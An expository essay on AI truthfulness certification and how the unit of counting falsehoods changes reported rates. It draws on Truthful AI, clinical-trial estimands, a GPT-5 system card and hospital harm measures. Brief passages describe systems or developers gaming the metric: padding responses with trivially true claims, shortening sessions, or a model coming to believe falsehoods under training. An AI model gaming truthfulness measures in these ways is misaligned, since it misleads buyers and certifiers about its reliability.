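# Counting AI falsehoods by session and by user in truthfulness certification

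## What a falsehood certificate measures

A truthfulness certificate is an evaluating body's statement that an AI system, usually a chatbot or another system that makes claims in ordinary language, rarely states falsehoods. Like a safety mark on an appliance, it lets buyers who cannot test the product rely on someone who has. The certifier has to define "rarely" as a rate, which could be falsehoods per claim, per response, per conversation or per person. The choice of unit can change the result by a large factor even when the system's behaviour stays the same.

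Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot ten questions about leaving her flat, five on Monday and five in a new conversation on Thursday. Each answer contains eight factual claims, and 79 of the 80 are true. The false claim is that her notice period is one month. Her lease requires two, so she could have to pay a month's rent on an empty flat.

Some vocabulary will help here. A *turn* is one user message and the system's response to it. A *session* is a bounded conversation made of one or more turns, so the tenant has had ten turns and two sessions. The wrong notice period is a *consequential falsehood*: a false statement by the system that could change what a reasonable user believes or does on a matter of weight. (Had the chatbot misstated the year in which the building went up, the statement would be false and, for her purposes, harmless.)

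The tenant's falsehood rate is 1 in 80 claims, or 1.25%. The *per-response falsehood rate*, the share of responses with at least one consequential falsehood, is 1 in 10. The *session exposure share*, the share of sessions with at least one, is 1 in 2. The *user exposure share*, the share of users who encounter at least one within a stated period, is 1 in 1. All four figures are correct, and the largest is 80 times the smallest.

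The falsehood rate can fall when the counting unit grows from a response to a session, but only if sessions differ in length. If all sessions have the same length, the share of sessions containing a falsehood is at least as high as the share of false responses. Suppose a system gives a hundred responses, ten in one long session where every answer is wrong and ninety in one-turn sessions where every answer is right. The per-response rate is 10%, but only 1 session in 91, or 1.1%, contains a falsehood. Converting one rate into another requires knowing how long the sessions are and where in them the errors fall.

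### Certification and the negligent falsehood

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) contains the fullest early proposal for such certificates. A certifier evaluates a system before its release and passes it only if it meets a standard of truthfulness. After release, an adjudicator decides whether statements that people report broke the standard. The adjudicator needs a record of what the system said and in what context. The certifier needs thorough access to the system before release and some assurance that the developer then deploys the same system. The paper offers no general technical way to provide that assurance and relies instead on occasional audits, with loss of the certificate among the penalties for cheating.

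A certifier judges a whole system, and no system that makes many statements is always right, so the verdict has to depend partly on how often the system is wrong. An adjudicator doesn't need a rate, because one bad statement is enough for a ruling.

Evans and colleagues considered a standard against harmful falsehoods. They rejected it as a starting point because tracing harm back to a statement takes a lot of work, and because people often do not notice that a falsehood has harmed them. They also considered a standard of honesty, meaning that a system asserts only what it believes. Applying this standard requires a way to read off a system's beliefs. It also creates a bad incentive, because if training rewards a false statement and penalises dishonesty, the system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood.

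That leaves plain truth, which needs two changes before anyone can enforce it as a standard. Evaluators do not know every truth, so the standard has to cover statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. It would also be unfair to penalise a system for a falsehood it had no way of detecting. The revised standard is therefore to avoid *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that a contemporary AI system could feasibly have recognised as such.

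To apply the test, evaluators could compare a statement with what other AI systems say in a similar situation. Alternatively, they could give each statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1, have a benchmark group of AI systems score it too, and call the statement negligent if both scores fall below a threshold. Both methods set the standard by AI systems in general rather than by the system being tested, so a company gains nothing by deploying a weak one. As the benchmark systems improve, more of an unchanged system's statements count as negligent and its measured rate rises, so a certificate needs to give a date with any rate of negligent falsehoods.

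"Negligent" and "consequential" are different filters. The chatbot's answer would be consequential but not negligent if the tenant's landlord had uploaded a doctored copy of the lease, while a careless error about the building's age would be negligent but inconsequential. Evans and colleagues want sanctions to rise sharply with severity, but by severity they mean distance from the truth, whereas consequence depends on how important the subject is. Both filters avoid the main objection to a harm standard, because a judge (the person or model that decides whether a statement is false) can apply them by looking at the statement and its context, without finding out what happened to the user. The filter for consequence also requires the judge to decide what matters to people, and two judges may well draw that line differently.

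The paper gives much less detail on how often falsehoods may occur. It defines a truthful system as one that "mostly successfully" avoids them. To measure a whole system, it proposes looking at the average frequency of negligent falsehoods and at how bad they get in the worst case. It lists possible denominators for the average, "per claim, per word, per question answered, or per conversation", but does not choose between them. A footnote warns that the wrong choice invites manipulation, since a developer whose score is falsehoods divided by claims can improve it by having the system make many obviously true claims. The paper suggests combining several metrics to address this.

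A count of falsehoods per conversation also differs from the session exposure share, because a session with five falsehoods adds five to the count but is only one exposed session. The list does not include a rate per user.

The paper's chapters on evaluation and governance do not set a maximum rate of falsehoods, so a certifier has no threshold to apply. The two figures they include are illustrations. A fall from one negligent falsehood in five statements to one in ten is an example of progress, and one in every 1,000 inputs is an example of a rate so low that a test would need thousands of inputs to measure it. Evans and colleagues expected the acceptable level to differ between domains and to tighten over time, which is reasonable for a paper written when GPT-3 was the leading example of a language model.

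One of their worst-case proposals does span several turns. An evaluator could require that a system never lie to conceal an earlier mistake, and could test this by having an automated questioner follow up each false answer. But a system either passes or fails this requirement, so the test doesn't produce a rate.

### Saying exactly what the number stands for

Drug regulators have long faced a version of this problem. Two trials could report the "effect" of the same drug but measure different things, because one counted patients who stopped taking it and the other did not. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for medicines regulators and the pharmaceutical industry, addressed this in its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), usually known as E9(R1).

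An *estimand* is the exact quantity that a measurement is meant to find. An *estimator* is the method for finding it, and an *estimate* is the number that the method produces. For a chatbot, the estimand might be the share of last month's sessions that contained a consequential falsehood. The estimator might be to draw 2,000 sessions at random, have a judge read them all, and divide the number that contained a consequential falsehood by 2,000. The estimate might be 3.1%. If a rival evaluator gets 9%, the two samples may have differed by chance, the judges may have differed, or the evaluators may have been measuring different quantities. If they were measuring different quantities, collecting more data will not resolve the disagreement.

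ICH insists that researchers define the question first, then the estimand, then the method, and that they not choose an estimand because its data are easy to collect. The warning applies well to AI evaluation, since a single response is much easier to grade than a long conversation.

ICH has trial designers define an estimand by specifying the treatment, the population of patients, the variable measured on each patient, and a summary for the whole population. They must also decide how to handle *intercurrent events*, which are events after treatment starts that affect what the measurements mean or whether they exist, such as a patient switching to another drug. ICH's framework is mainly for comparing treatments, whereas a certificate usually describes one system and so needs no comparison. The "treatment" becomes the system, with its version and settings. The other parts adapt as follows,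 with a made-up certificate as the example.

| Attribute | Counterpart in a trial | Example for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Patients who are the target of the question | All sessions of adult users with the public version |
| Unit | Always the patient | The session |
| Event | The variable | At least one consequential falsehood |
| Period | When and for how long the trial measures | Sessions begun between January and March |
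| Later events | Intercurrent events | A falsehood counts even if the system corrects it afterwards |
| Summary figure | Population-level summary | Percentage of sessions with the event |

ICH does not list the unit separately, because a trial obtains the variable "for each patient" and no one proposes a different unit. For AI systems, the unit is the attribute most open to choice and the easiest to leave vague when reporting error rates.

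The row on later events also hides a real decision. Suppose 60 sessions in 1,000 contain a consequential falsehood, and in 25 of them the system corrects itself before the session ends. ICH describes several strategies for such cases. Under a *treatment policy* strategy the later event makes no difference, so all 60 sessions count and the rate is 6%. Under a *composite* strategy the later event becomes part of the outcome: the certifier defines the event as a falsehood still uncorrected at the end, 35 sessions count, and the rate is 3.5%. A *while on treatment* strategy counts only what happens before the later event, which would suit a customer-service chatbot that hands some users over to a human agent. A *hypothetical* strategy estimates what would have happened without the event, for instance how many falsehoods would have stood if no user had ever challenged the system. (A fifth strategy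 restricts the population to cases defined by whether the event would occur under each treatment, and ICH cautions that it usually needs strong assumptions.)

Whether 6% or 3.5% is the better measure depends on when the correction comes and who noticed the mistake. If the tenant sends her notice before the false answer is corrected, the correction comes too late for her, and 6% describes her risk better. Leaving out every corrected falsehood also gives the system credit for errors that sharp users caught on their own.

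ICH's distinction between missing data and data that do not exist is also useful here. If a company deletes the log of a session, the later turns are missing and the estimator must account for them, but if the user left after two turns, a third turn never existed. Some of the framework is still unsettled even in clinical trials. In December 2025, *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, 2025) still listed topics in E9(R1) that need clarification.

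### What developers have published

A chart in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows how a leading developer reported such rates in August 2025. OpenAI has since brought out newer models and newer cards, so the figures are history, but they show clearly what changes with the unit. OpenAI gave its models prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on, and had a grading model with web access look for factual errors in the responses. OpenAI reported these results:

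| Model | Claims with a minor or major error | Responses with at least one major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The two percentages for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 family, are close but measure different things. The claim rate is the share of claims with any error, while the response rate is the share of responses with at least one major error. If 7.2 correct claims make up 95.5% of an average response, the response contains about 7.5 claims, of which 0.34 are wrong. The share of responses with any error, minor or major, could then be anywhere from 4.8% to about 34%.

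Comparisons between models also depend on whether errors are counted by claim or by response. The error rate of gpt-5-thinking was 65% lower than that of its predecessor, o3, by claim and 78% lower by response. o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o by claim but slightly worse by response. Noise might explain both of those small gaps, but a buyer using this chart to choose between o3 and GPT-4o would first have to decide which measure to use.

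The estimator also calls for some caution, because people who independently checked the claims extracted by the grading model agreed with its verdict 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the humans did. This is some support for using the grader, although OpenAI was checking its own tool. Given this disagreement, the ranking of gpt-5-thinking above o3 looks more reliable than the exact level of 4.8%.

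The population of prompts matters at least as much. OpenAI reported that the same gpt-5-thinking, without web access, had a hallucination rate (here, the share of wrong answers) of 40% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Certificates with rates of 40% and 4.5% could both describe this model accurately.

If the tenant uses gpt-5-thinking, she may want to know her chance of getting through a ten-turn session without a major error. Neither percentage is enough to work this out. If 4.8% of responses contain a major error, 1,000 ten-turn sessions would include 480 such responses out of 10,000. If those errors were concentrated in as few sessions as possible, they would fill 48 sessions and the other 952 would have none. If they were spread as widely as possible, 480 sessions would have one each. The same response rate is therefore compatible with a session exposure share as low as 4.8%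 or as high as 48%. The chart also doesn't show how long real sessions run, whether errors become more common late in a conversation, or how often the model corrects itself.

OpenAI had the means to look at longer exchanges, since the card describes a set of multi-turn conversations used to test for disallowed content. For factual errors, the card gives no number of turns, and the unit is still the claim or the response. When OpenAI measured sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) in live traffic, it again sampled responses at random.

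### Rates and certificates in the market

A figure with a vague unit has already led to a legal settlement. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells AI documentation tools to hospitals, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas attorney general considered the company's accuracy figures likely false. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024), Pieces agreed in a September 2024 settlement to disclose what its accuracy figures mean if it advertises any in future. The company denies any violation and, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, stands by its error rate.

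Both accounts quote the rate without a unit, so it could mean one severe error per 100,000 notes or one per 100,000 sentences. If a clinical note runs to fifty sentences, the second reading could mean an error in as many as one note in 2,000, which is fifty times the rate under the first. The duty to disclose is close to a duty to publish the estimand, the exact quantity being estimated, and it would have been useful whether or not the original number was right.

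Certificates for AI systems already exist, but their purpose is broader than truthfulness. One is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions) from AIUC, a company that also arranges insurance for them. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate, reports that its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. BSI, which audits companies' operational controls for the scheme, describes it as a combination of adversarial testing and structured audit. Adversarial testing is a good way to find weaknesses, but the share of these tests that a system fails is not the share of ordinary sessions that go wrong, because the tests are designed to find failures.

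Insurers use yet another unit, the financial loss. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that the policy covers financial losses caused by hallucinations. Paying per loss comes close to the harm standard that Evans and colleagues set aside as too hard to judge. Insurers have to judge harm whenever a customer files a claim, so their records might one day show which falsehoods are expensive. The records would not show how many users encountered a falsehood and lost nothing, or lost something and never noticed.

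None of these three descriptions of AIUC-1 mentions a falsehood rate by session or by user. We know of no certification scheme, proposed or working, that uses such a rate. The closest match is in *Truthful AI*, which includes "per conversation" in its list of options. Such a scheme may still exist, and the obvious places to look are the standards of the International Organization for Standardization, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the European Union.

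## The share of sessions that contain a consequential falsehood

The session exposure share is the probability that K, the number of consequential falsehoods in a randomly chosen session, is at least 1.

The share depends heavily on how long sessions are. Suppose every response has the same probability p of containing a consequential falsehood, and an error in one response makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. One response is clean with probability 1 − p, two in a row with probability (1 − p)^2, and n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case the session contains a falsehood, so its chance of exposure is

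1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1%, a ten-turn session has a 0.99^10, or 90.4%, chance of containing no consequential falsehoods, and therefore a 9.6% chance of containing at least one. That chance rises to 26% at 30 turns and 63% at 100 turns. It grows more slowly than the number of turns because a session with several falsehoods is counted only once.

OpenAI found a major error in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses. At that rate, the formula implies that 39% of ten-turn sessions contain at least one major error. This is close to the maximum of 48% because the formula assumes that errors occur independently. If errors cluster in a few sessions, the true share is lower.

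In real traffic, a harmless event also occurs in a larger share of sessions than of messages. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) found that desktop users in the US went from ChatGPT to an outside website after 1.3% of messages but in 5.4% of sessions. The message figure covers only July 2025, while the session figure covers ten months.

### Sessions of different lengths

Sessions vary in length, so the formula must be averaged over session lengths. If f(n) is the share of sessions with n turns, the session exposure share is the sum of f(n) × [1 − (1 − p)^n] over all n.

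Most sessions are short. According to *ThoughtTrace* (2026), over 60% of the conversations in WildChat and 67% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M, two large collections of chatbot conversations, consist of a single question and answer. In the customer-service chats used in *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), 24.3% had one user turn, the median was three, and the 95th percentile was ten.

Averages are higher because a few conversations are very long. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) counted a mean of 3.3 answers per conversation in WildChat and 6.9 in ShareChat, a collection of chats that users had shared publicly. They counted only answers that the user replied to, which suited their study of how users react but excludes one-answer chats and any final answer in a longer chat that got no reply. Anyone measuring falsehoods would have to include those answers, since they are the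 last ones users receive.

Here is an invented population of 1,000 sessions with roughly this shape, again with p = 1%:

| Turns in session | Sessions | Chance of exposure | Expected exposed sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 1.0% | 6.0 |
| 4 | 250 | 3.9% | 9.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 9.6% | 9.6 |
| 40 | 50 | 33.1% | 16.6 |

About 4.2% of sessions contain a consequential falsehood. The 40-turn sessions are only 5% of the total but 39% of those with a falsehood, so a certifier who left out unusually long conversations as outliers would get a much lower share for the same system.

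Putting the mean length, 4.6 turns, straight into the formula instead of using the table gives 4.5%, which is slightly too high. This shortcut always overestimates the share when lengths vary, because each extra turn adds less than the one before to the probability that a session contains a consequential falsehood. The difference hardly matters at p = 1%, but at p = 10% the shortcut gives 38%, while the correct average is 26%.

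### Where a session begins and ends

A session is n consecutive turns, and someone has to decide where it ends. The certifier can treat everything in one chat window as a session (a *thread*), start a new session after a set period of inactivity (a *gap*), or treat all the turns in which the user pursues one goal as a session (a *task*).

The tenant asked five questions on Monday and five more in a new conversation on Thursday. Suppose she was given the wrong notice period on Monday and took a 50-minute lunch break partway through that day's questions. If each thread counts as a session, she had two sessions, one of them exposed, so her rate is 50%. If a 30-minute gap starts a new session, she had three, and the rate is 33%. If each task counts as a session, she had one, since all ten questions were about leaving her flat, and the rate is 100%.

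Threads are the simplest unit to use because the log already records them, but their length depends on the product's design. Agnes AI, a chatbot platform in Singapore, gave each user one permanent thread at the time of the experiment reported in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026). The 9,586 threads averaged 10.8 turns. The researchers split these threads after every 30 minutes of inactivity and got 16,511 sessions averaging about 6.3 turns.

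The study did not measure falsehoods, but suppose 1% of the responses had been false. As a rough estimate from the mean lengths, about 10.3% of threads would contain a falsehood, compared with 6.1% of sessions. Roughly 1,000 threads or sessions would contain one either way. The rate is lower for sessions because splitting the threads adds thousands of sessions without a falsehood to the denominator.

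Cutting threads into pieces usually lowers the share but can also raise it. If a thread has falsehoods on both sides of the cut, one exposed session becomes two. With 6 exposed sessions in 100, such a cut raises the share to 7 in 101, or 6.9%, while cutting a clean session lowers it to 6 in 101, or 5.9%.

Users sometimes return to an old thread even when they can open a new one. *Mitigating the Carbon Footprint of Chatbots as Consumers* (2025) found that most pauses within a chatbot conversation were short but some lasted several days. A gap rule would separate these visits using only timestamps.

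The usual gap is 30 minutes, a convention from early web research. *User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time* (Halfaker, Keyes and colleagues, 2014) traces it to a 1995 study of web browsing that found a mean of 9.3 minutes between user actions. The 1995 researchers added 1.5 standard deviations to get 25.5 minutes, which others later rounded to 30. This procedure does not show that a half-hour gap marks a change of activity.

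Researchers have disagreed about whether there is a natural cut-off between one session and the next. *What's in a Session* (2010) concluded from web traffic that a robust definition of a session "cannot be based on a simple timeout". Halfaker and colleagues thought a timeout could work. They plotted the times between each user's actions on a logarithmic scale, using logs from Wikipedia, AOL search, an online game and several other services. Most of the plots had one hump at around a minute and another at around a day, with a valley near one hour. They set each threshold at the point where a pause was equally likely to fall within a session or between two sessions.

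The fitted thresholds ran from 14 minutes, for the break between two games, to 335 minutes, for questions posted on a programming site. Page views on Wikipedia's desktop site gave 46 minutes and AOL searches gave 115. Halfaker and colleagues recommend about an hour as a rule of thumb. Chatbot use is probably more like searching and reading than like playing games or posting programming questions, but checking this would require repeating the analysis on chatbot logs.

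AI agents complicate this because they send requests faster than people do, often in parallel. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) grouped the queries in agents' search logs by similarity of meaning and also imposed a ten-minute limit.

A certifier can start measuring before settling on the right threshold. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *The New Shape of Search*, used the 30-minute convention to study AI assistants, then recomputed their results at 15 and 60 minutes. Only some of the shares stayed stable. Running the same check on a falsehood rate would take little extra work, since the judge's verdicts on individual responses stay the same and only the grouping changes.

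A gap in activity separates sittings, though, and a person can pursue one goal over several sittings or several goals in one. For *Beyond the Session Timeout* (2008), Jones and Klinkner had annotators review three days of searches by each of 312 people and label what each person was trying to find. A 30-minute timeout would have split 15% of the individual goals. Of the larger projects, 17% were interleaved with others or resumed after them, so no way of cutting the timeline could have separated them. Timeouts of any length reached at most 70% precision in finding task boundaries. These results don't contradict Halfaker and colleagues, who set out to find periods of continuous activity and explicitly distinguished these from tasks.

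For chatbots, several research teams have divided conversations by topic instead:

- *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) started with over 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 users and split the longer sessions wherever consecutive prompts stopped sharing uncommon words. This produced about 395,000 conversations, or fewer than three prompts each.
- *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026) had GPT-4.1 split 815 threads by topic and obtained 1,267 segments.
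- *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025) studied teachers in Sierra Leone who used a chatbot through WhatsApp, which offered no button for starting a new conversation. A language model grouped their messages by common goal, with a limit of 48 hours between messages. It classed 66% of queries as the start of a new conversation, which implies about 1.5 queries in each.

The task is probably the unit that matters most to the tenant, who wants to know whether she can get out of her lease without a costly mistake. It is also the hardest unit to audit, because a second judge has to decide what counts as one goal. Two certifiers with different judges could get different rates from the same log and the same list of falsehoods.

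Splitting a thread into sessions at each one-hour gap seems like a sensible default for a certificate. An auditor can reproduce the split exactly, and a user who returns after three days starts a new session. The certifier could add a task-based rate from a smaller sample. The certificate has to state whichever rule it uses, because readers can't interpret a session exposure share without knowing how sessions were divided.

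### The number of falsehoods and the chance of the first

The session exposure share leaves out how many falsehoods an exposed session contains. The *expected number of falsehoods per session*, the average of K, includes this. It equals the share multiplied by the average number of falsehoods in an exposed session. Since an exposed session contains at least one falsehood, the share can never exceed the expected number.

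If each false response contains one falsehood, the expected number of falsehoods in a session is p × n. At p = 1%, this is 0.10 for ten turns and 0.30 for thirty, while the chance of at least one falsehood is 9.6% and 26%, respectively. The two figures are nearly equal when sessions are short and errors are rare. They differ more when sessions are long or when some sessions contain many falsehoods.

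The average number of falsehoods per turn and the share of sessions that contain one can rank systems differently. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) compared five versions of a chatbot for Indian consumer law, with a language model playing the customer. An automated detector looked for hallucinations and dropped those it scored below 4 for severity on a scale of 1 to 5. The version called EditorBot averaged fewer hallucinations per turn than the one called FactChecker (0.45 versus 0.59), but more of its chats contained at least one (57% versus 50%).

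This is a good illustration but weak evidence about the two bots. The simulations drew on summaries of 30 earlier chats. If each version produced 30 chats, as the percentages suggest, the shares differ by two chats, 17 against 15. When human reviewers checked the detector on a separate set of conversations, only about 54% of its flags were correct.

A third summary is the *first-error chance*, h(t), which is the probability that the first falsehood appears at turn t, among sessions that have reached that turn without one. The chance of getting through t turns without a falsehood is (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)), and the chance of exposure by turn t is 1 minus that product. If every h(t) equals p, this reduces to the original formula.

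One system might have a 1.25% chance of a first error at every turn, while another has a 0.5% chance at each of the first ten turns and 2% at each of the next ten. After 20 turns, 22% of sessions with either system contain an error. After ten turns, the share is 12% for the first system and 5% for the second. Someone with a quick question should prefer the second system, but a report that gave only the share for 20-turn sessions would hide the difference.

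The first-error chance does not measure what happens after the first falsehood, so a certifier who wants to know that needs the expected number of falsehoods or the per-response falsehood rate.

### The same choice in statistics and in hospitals

The same arithmetic applies when statisticians run many tests at once. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is nothing to find. Twenty such independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and produce one on average. The 64% is the *familywise error rate*, and the average of one is the *per-family error rate*. If a response is a test and a session is a family, the familywise error rate corresponds to the session exposure share and the per-family error rate to the expected number of falsehoods.

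The familywise rate cannot exceed the sum of the individual tests' error rates, whether or not the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction therefore divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. By the same bound, a certifier who wants at most 1% of ten-turn sessions to contain a falsehood can ask for a per-response rate of at most 0.1% in those sessions, without knowing how errors depend on one another. This may be stricter than necessary, because if errors cluster, the share would stay below 1% even at a somewhat higher per-response rate.

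Statisticians also have no mathematical rule for deciding which tests belong in a family, which could cover one table, one paper or one career. They choose based on the decision that the tests will inform, and a certifier choosing between threads and tasks has to do the same. The parallel is weaker for remedies. A statistician can immediately make each test stricter and accept that it will miss more real effects. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is to decline more questions, which has a drawback that none of these rates measures.

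Hospitals have been choosing between such measures for years. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, publishes a method in which trained reviewers search a random sample of patient records for signs of harm. Griffin and Resar (2009), in *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events*, tell hospitals to present the results in three ways. *Reflections on the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) Global Trigger Tool* gives typical values for each:

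| Hospital measure | Typical result | Counterpart for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse events per 1,000 patient-days | About 90 | Falsehoods per 1,000 turns |
| Adverse events per 100 admissions | About 40 | Falsehoods per 100 sessions |
| Percentage of admissions with an adverse event | About 30% | Session exposure share |

The last two rows give an average of about 1.3 harmful events per admission with any harm. If events occurred at random with an average of 0.4 per admission, about 33% of admissions would have at least one. The typical figure of 30% is a little lower, which would be consistent with some clustering of events within admissions, but differences in length of stay could produce the same gap, and the figures are round.

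Griffin and Resar recommend the rate per patient-day for tracking harm over time. They describe the percentage of admissions as convenient for lay leaders but "less sensitive to improvement", because it does not count second and third events. Likewise, if a chatbot developer reduces the falsehoods in its worst sessions from five to two, the expected number falls but the session exposure share does not change. The share is therefore a poor guide for engineers, but it may still be the right number for a buyer, who wants to know how often a conversation has no serious error.

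Griffin and Resar's method also leaves out any judgement of whether an event was preventable. They argue that if the set of countable events changed with what was preventable at the time, comparisons over the years would become meaningless. A rate of negligent falsehoods has this problem, since the standard rises as AI systems improve. Counting consequential falsehoods avoids it, provided that the certifier doesn't change what counts as "consequential".

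### Corrected, repeated, borrowed and discarded falsehoods

Suppose the chatbot tells the tenant her notice period is one month, then says two turns later that it misread the lease and the period is two months. The session counts under an *ever exposed* rule (the treatment policy strategy from drug trials) but not under a *left uncorrected at the end* rule (the composite strategy).

The main argument for the "ever exposed" rule is still that a correction can come too late. The rule is also simpler to apply, because the judge does not have to decide whether a correction was clear enough or was itself wrong.

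Its weakness is that a system gets the same score whether it admits its mistakes or defends them, so a developer who only wants to improve that score has no reason to encourage admissions. The "left uncorrected" rule rewards admissions, and it reflects what the user has been told by the end of the session.

But that rule makes the result depend on timing. A falsehood in the last response can't be corrected within the session, while one in the second response of a long session has many chances to be. A system therefore looks worse when users leave early and better when they argue. In the two collections that Biswas and Lin studied, users questioned or disputed only 28.7% of the answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation and received a reply. In the other cases they went on without any visible check. (This covers both true and false answers, and some users may have checked elsewhere.)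 If a system corrects itself only when challenged, many of its falsehoods will remain uncorrected.

"Ever exposed" is the better headline figure for a certificate, with the share left uncorrected printed next to it. The difference between the two shows how often the system or its users corrected the falsehood, so the developer gets credit for corrections while the original errors still count. It seems fair to make an exception when the system corrects itself within the same response, before the user has had a chance to act. The judge can then treat the response as a whole and count no falsehood.

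Repetition within a session is easier to handle with the session exposure share than with the other measures, because the session counts only once. If the chatbot gives the wrong notice period in five responses, the per-response rate counts all five. The expected number of falsehoods counts one or five, depending on whether the certifier counts distinct false claims or each time the system makes one. Counting distinct claims is better for learning how many things the system gets wrong. Repetition across sessions does affect the share. If the chatbot gives the wrong period on Monday and again in a new thread on Thursday, both sessions should count, since either could mislead the user.

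Sometimes the user introduces the falsehood. *Temporal Graph Network* (Rathore, Aneesh and Singh, 2026) reproduces a conversation in which the user asks which psychic phenomenon has been scientifically demonstrated, and the system replies that experiments have demonstrated remote viewing. In another, a user asks about Chen Li of Harvard, a fictional professor, and the system says it has heard of him and describes his research. Both conversations count because the system states the falsehood itself and adds to it.

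The case is harder when the chatbot accepts the user's mistake without comment. The tenant writes that her notice period is one month and asks when to send her letter if she wants to leave on 30 June. The chatbot answers "by 31 May" without mentioning the notice period. That date is right for the period she gave but wrong for her actual situation, and a reasonable user would act on it. A workable rule is to read the answer as advice about her real situation and count it as a falsehood if the system had access to the lease. If it had only her word, the answer was conditional on what she said, and the mistake is hers.

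The hospital method makes a similar distinction, but with a different cutoff. Griffin and Resar count harm that was already present on admission, because they want to measure what the patient experienced, but only if medical care caused it. By analogy, a falsehood that the chatbot told the user in an earlier session, and that the user now repeats, would count again once the chatbot accepts it. A falsehood that the user heard from a neighbour would not count until the chatbot endorses it.

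Judges will find these cases difficult. Rathore and colleagues' detector gives one verdict per conversation, as a session exposure share requires. It classed the Chen Li conversation as factual. It detected a problem in the psychic one but assigned that conversation to the wrong category.

The last case is a discarded draft. A user asks for a cover letter, the chatbot writes that she holds a professional licence she doesn't have, and she throws the letter away. Griffin and Resar would leave out the hospital equivalent, an error that reached the patient but did no harm. For a certificate, it makes more sense to count the false claim. By definition, whether a falsehood is consequential depends on what it could lead a reasonable user to do, and she could have sent the letter. Also, a chat log rarely shows whether someone used a draft, so the judge would have to guess if the rule depended on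 it. A false sentence in a short story shouldn't count, since nobody would take it as a claim about the world.

### The objection from long sessions

The most serious complaint about the session exposure share is that it makes good systems look bad. Suppose two chatbots each make a consequential error in 1% of responses. People stay with one for 20 turns because it is helpful and leave the other after three because it is dull. The formula gives 18% for the helpful chatbot and 3% for the dull one. If users of the dull chatbot then open six more sessions to finish their work, they meet about as many falsehoods as users of the helpful one, but the published rate stays at 3%. A developer could also deliberately shorten sessions to lower the rate.

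Designers can change how much people talk to a chatbot without changing the model. In the experiment on Agnes AI, the platform randomly gave about half of the users a warmer and more expressive persona by changing only the model's written instructions. The persona increased interaction among people who came to socialise or explore a topic, but had little immediate effect on those who came to get a task done. If the extra turns made sessions longer, they would have raised the session exposure share even with every response as accurate as before. More interaction did not necessarily mean more finished output in the study, so longer sessions should not be assumed to be more useful.

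Someone who spends 20 turns with the helpful chatbot does have an 18% chance of encountering a falsehood, which is worth knowing before acting on the conversation. The raw share of sessions with a falsehood needs no adjustment to describe what happens in use, but it is misleading for comparing systems because it depends on session length as well as accuracy.

One remedy is to have every system complete the same conversations of a standard length, for example ten turns, and report the share that contain a consequential falsehood. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) uses a related design, putting the same true-or-false questions to models at the end of conversations of 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21 turns. This isolates the effect of length on the final answer. To calculate the share of sessions with a consequential falsehood, a certifier would also have to grade every earlier answer.

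Someone has to write standard conversations, and simulated users do not write like real ones. In *Screen Before You Serve*, the median real customer wrote 19 words and took three turns. The median simulated customer wrote 111 words and took six, and a quarter of the simulated chats reached the eight-turn limit. A rate measured on such chats may be a fair way to compare the tested systems but still be wrong for all of them in real use.

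The other remedy is to use the first-error chances to plot the share of sessions that contain a falsehood by a given turn, such as turn 1, 5 or 10, and publish the curve. The curves for the helpful and the dull chatbot would match for the first three turns, after which the dull one's would stop for lack of data. A buyer whose staff ask quick questions can look at the early turns, and one who wants a research assistant can look at the later ones. Anyone who needs a single number can apply the same mix of session lengths to both curves, much as epidemiologists compare death rates in two countries by applying the same mix of ages.

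The curve is the better remedy where there is enough traffic, because it uses real conversations and keeps the information about timing. It becomes less reliable at later turns. In the invented population above, only 50 of 1,000 sessions go beyond turn 10, and the people who continue may be asking harder questions than those who left.

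## How errors depend on one another across turns

The formula for the session exposure share assumes that errors occur independently of one another. (An *error* here means a response with at least one consequential falsehood.) Real conversations often break this assumption. Suppose the tenant gets three false answers in one session. This could have happened in several ways:

- Her flat may fall under an unusual local law that the chatbot knows little about, so all her questions are hard. This is *clustering*, the concentration of errors in some sessions or users because their questions are harder, without one error causing another.
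- The chatbot may have got the notice period wrong and then used it to work out a wrong moving date and a wrong final payment. This is *propagation*, in which an earlier error makes later errors in the same session more likely.
- She may have been sure from the start that one month was enough, and repeated it until the chatbot agreed.

Other things reduce errors as a session goes on. The user may notice a mistake and get the chatbot to correct it, or her questions may become narrower and easier.

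### Clustering

If 1% of all responses in a set of ten-turn sessions are errors, and the errors are independent, 9.6% of the sessions contain at least one. At the same error rate, the share is lower if some sessions are harder than others.

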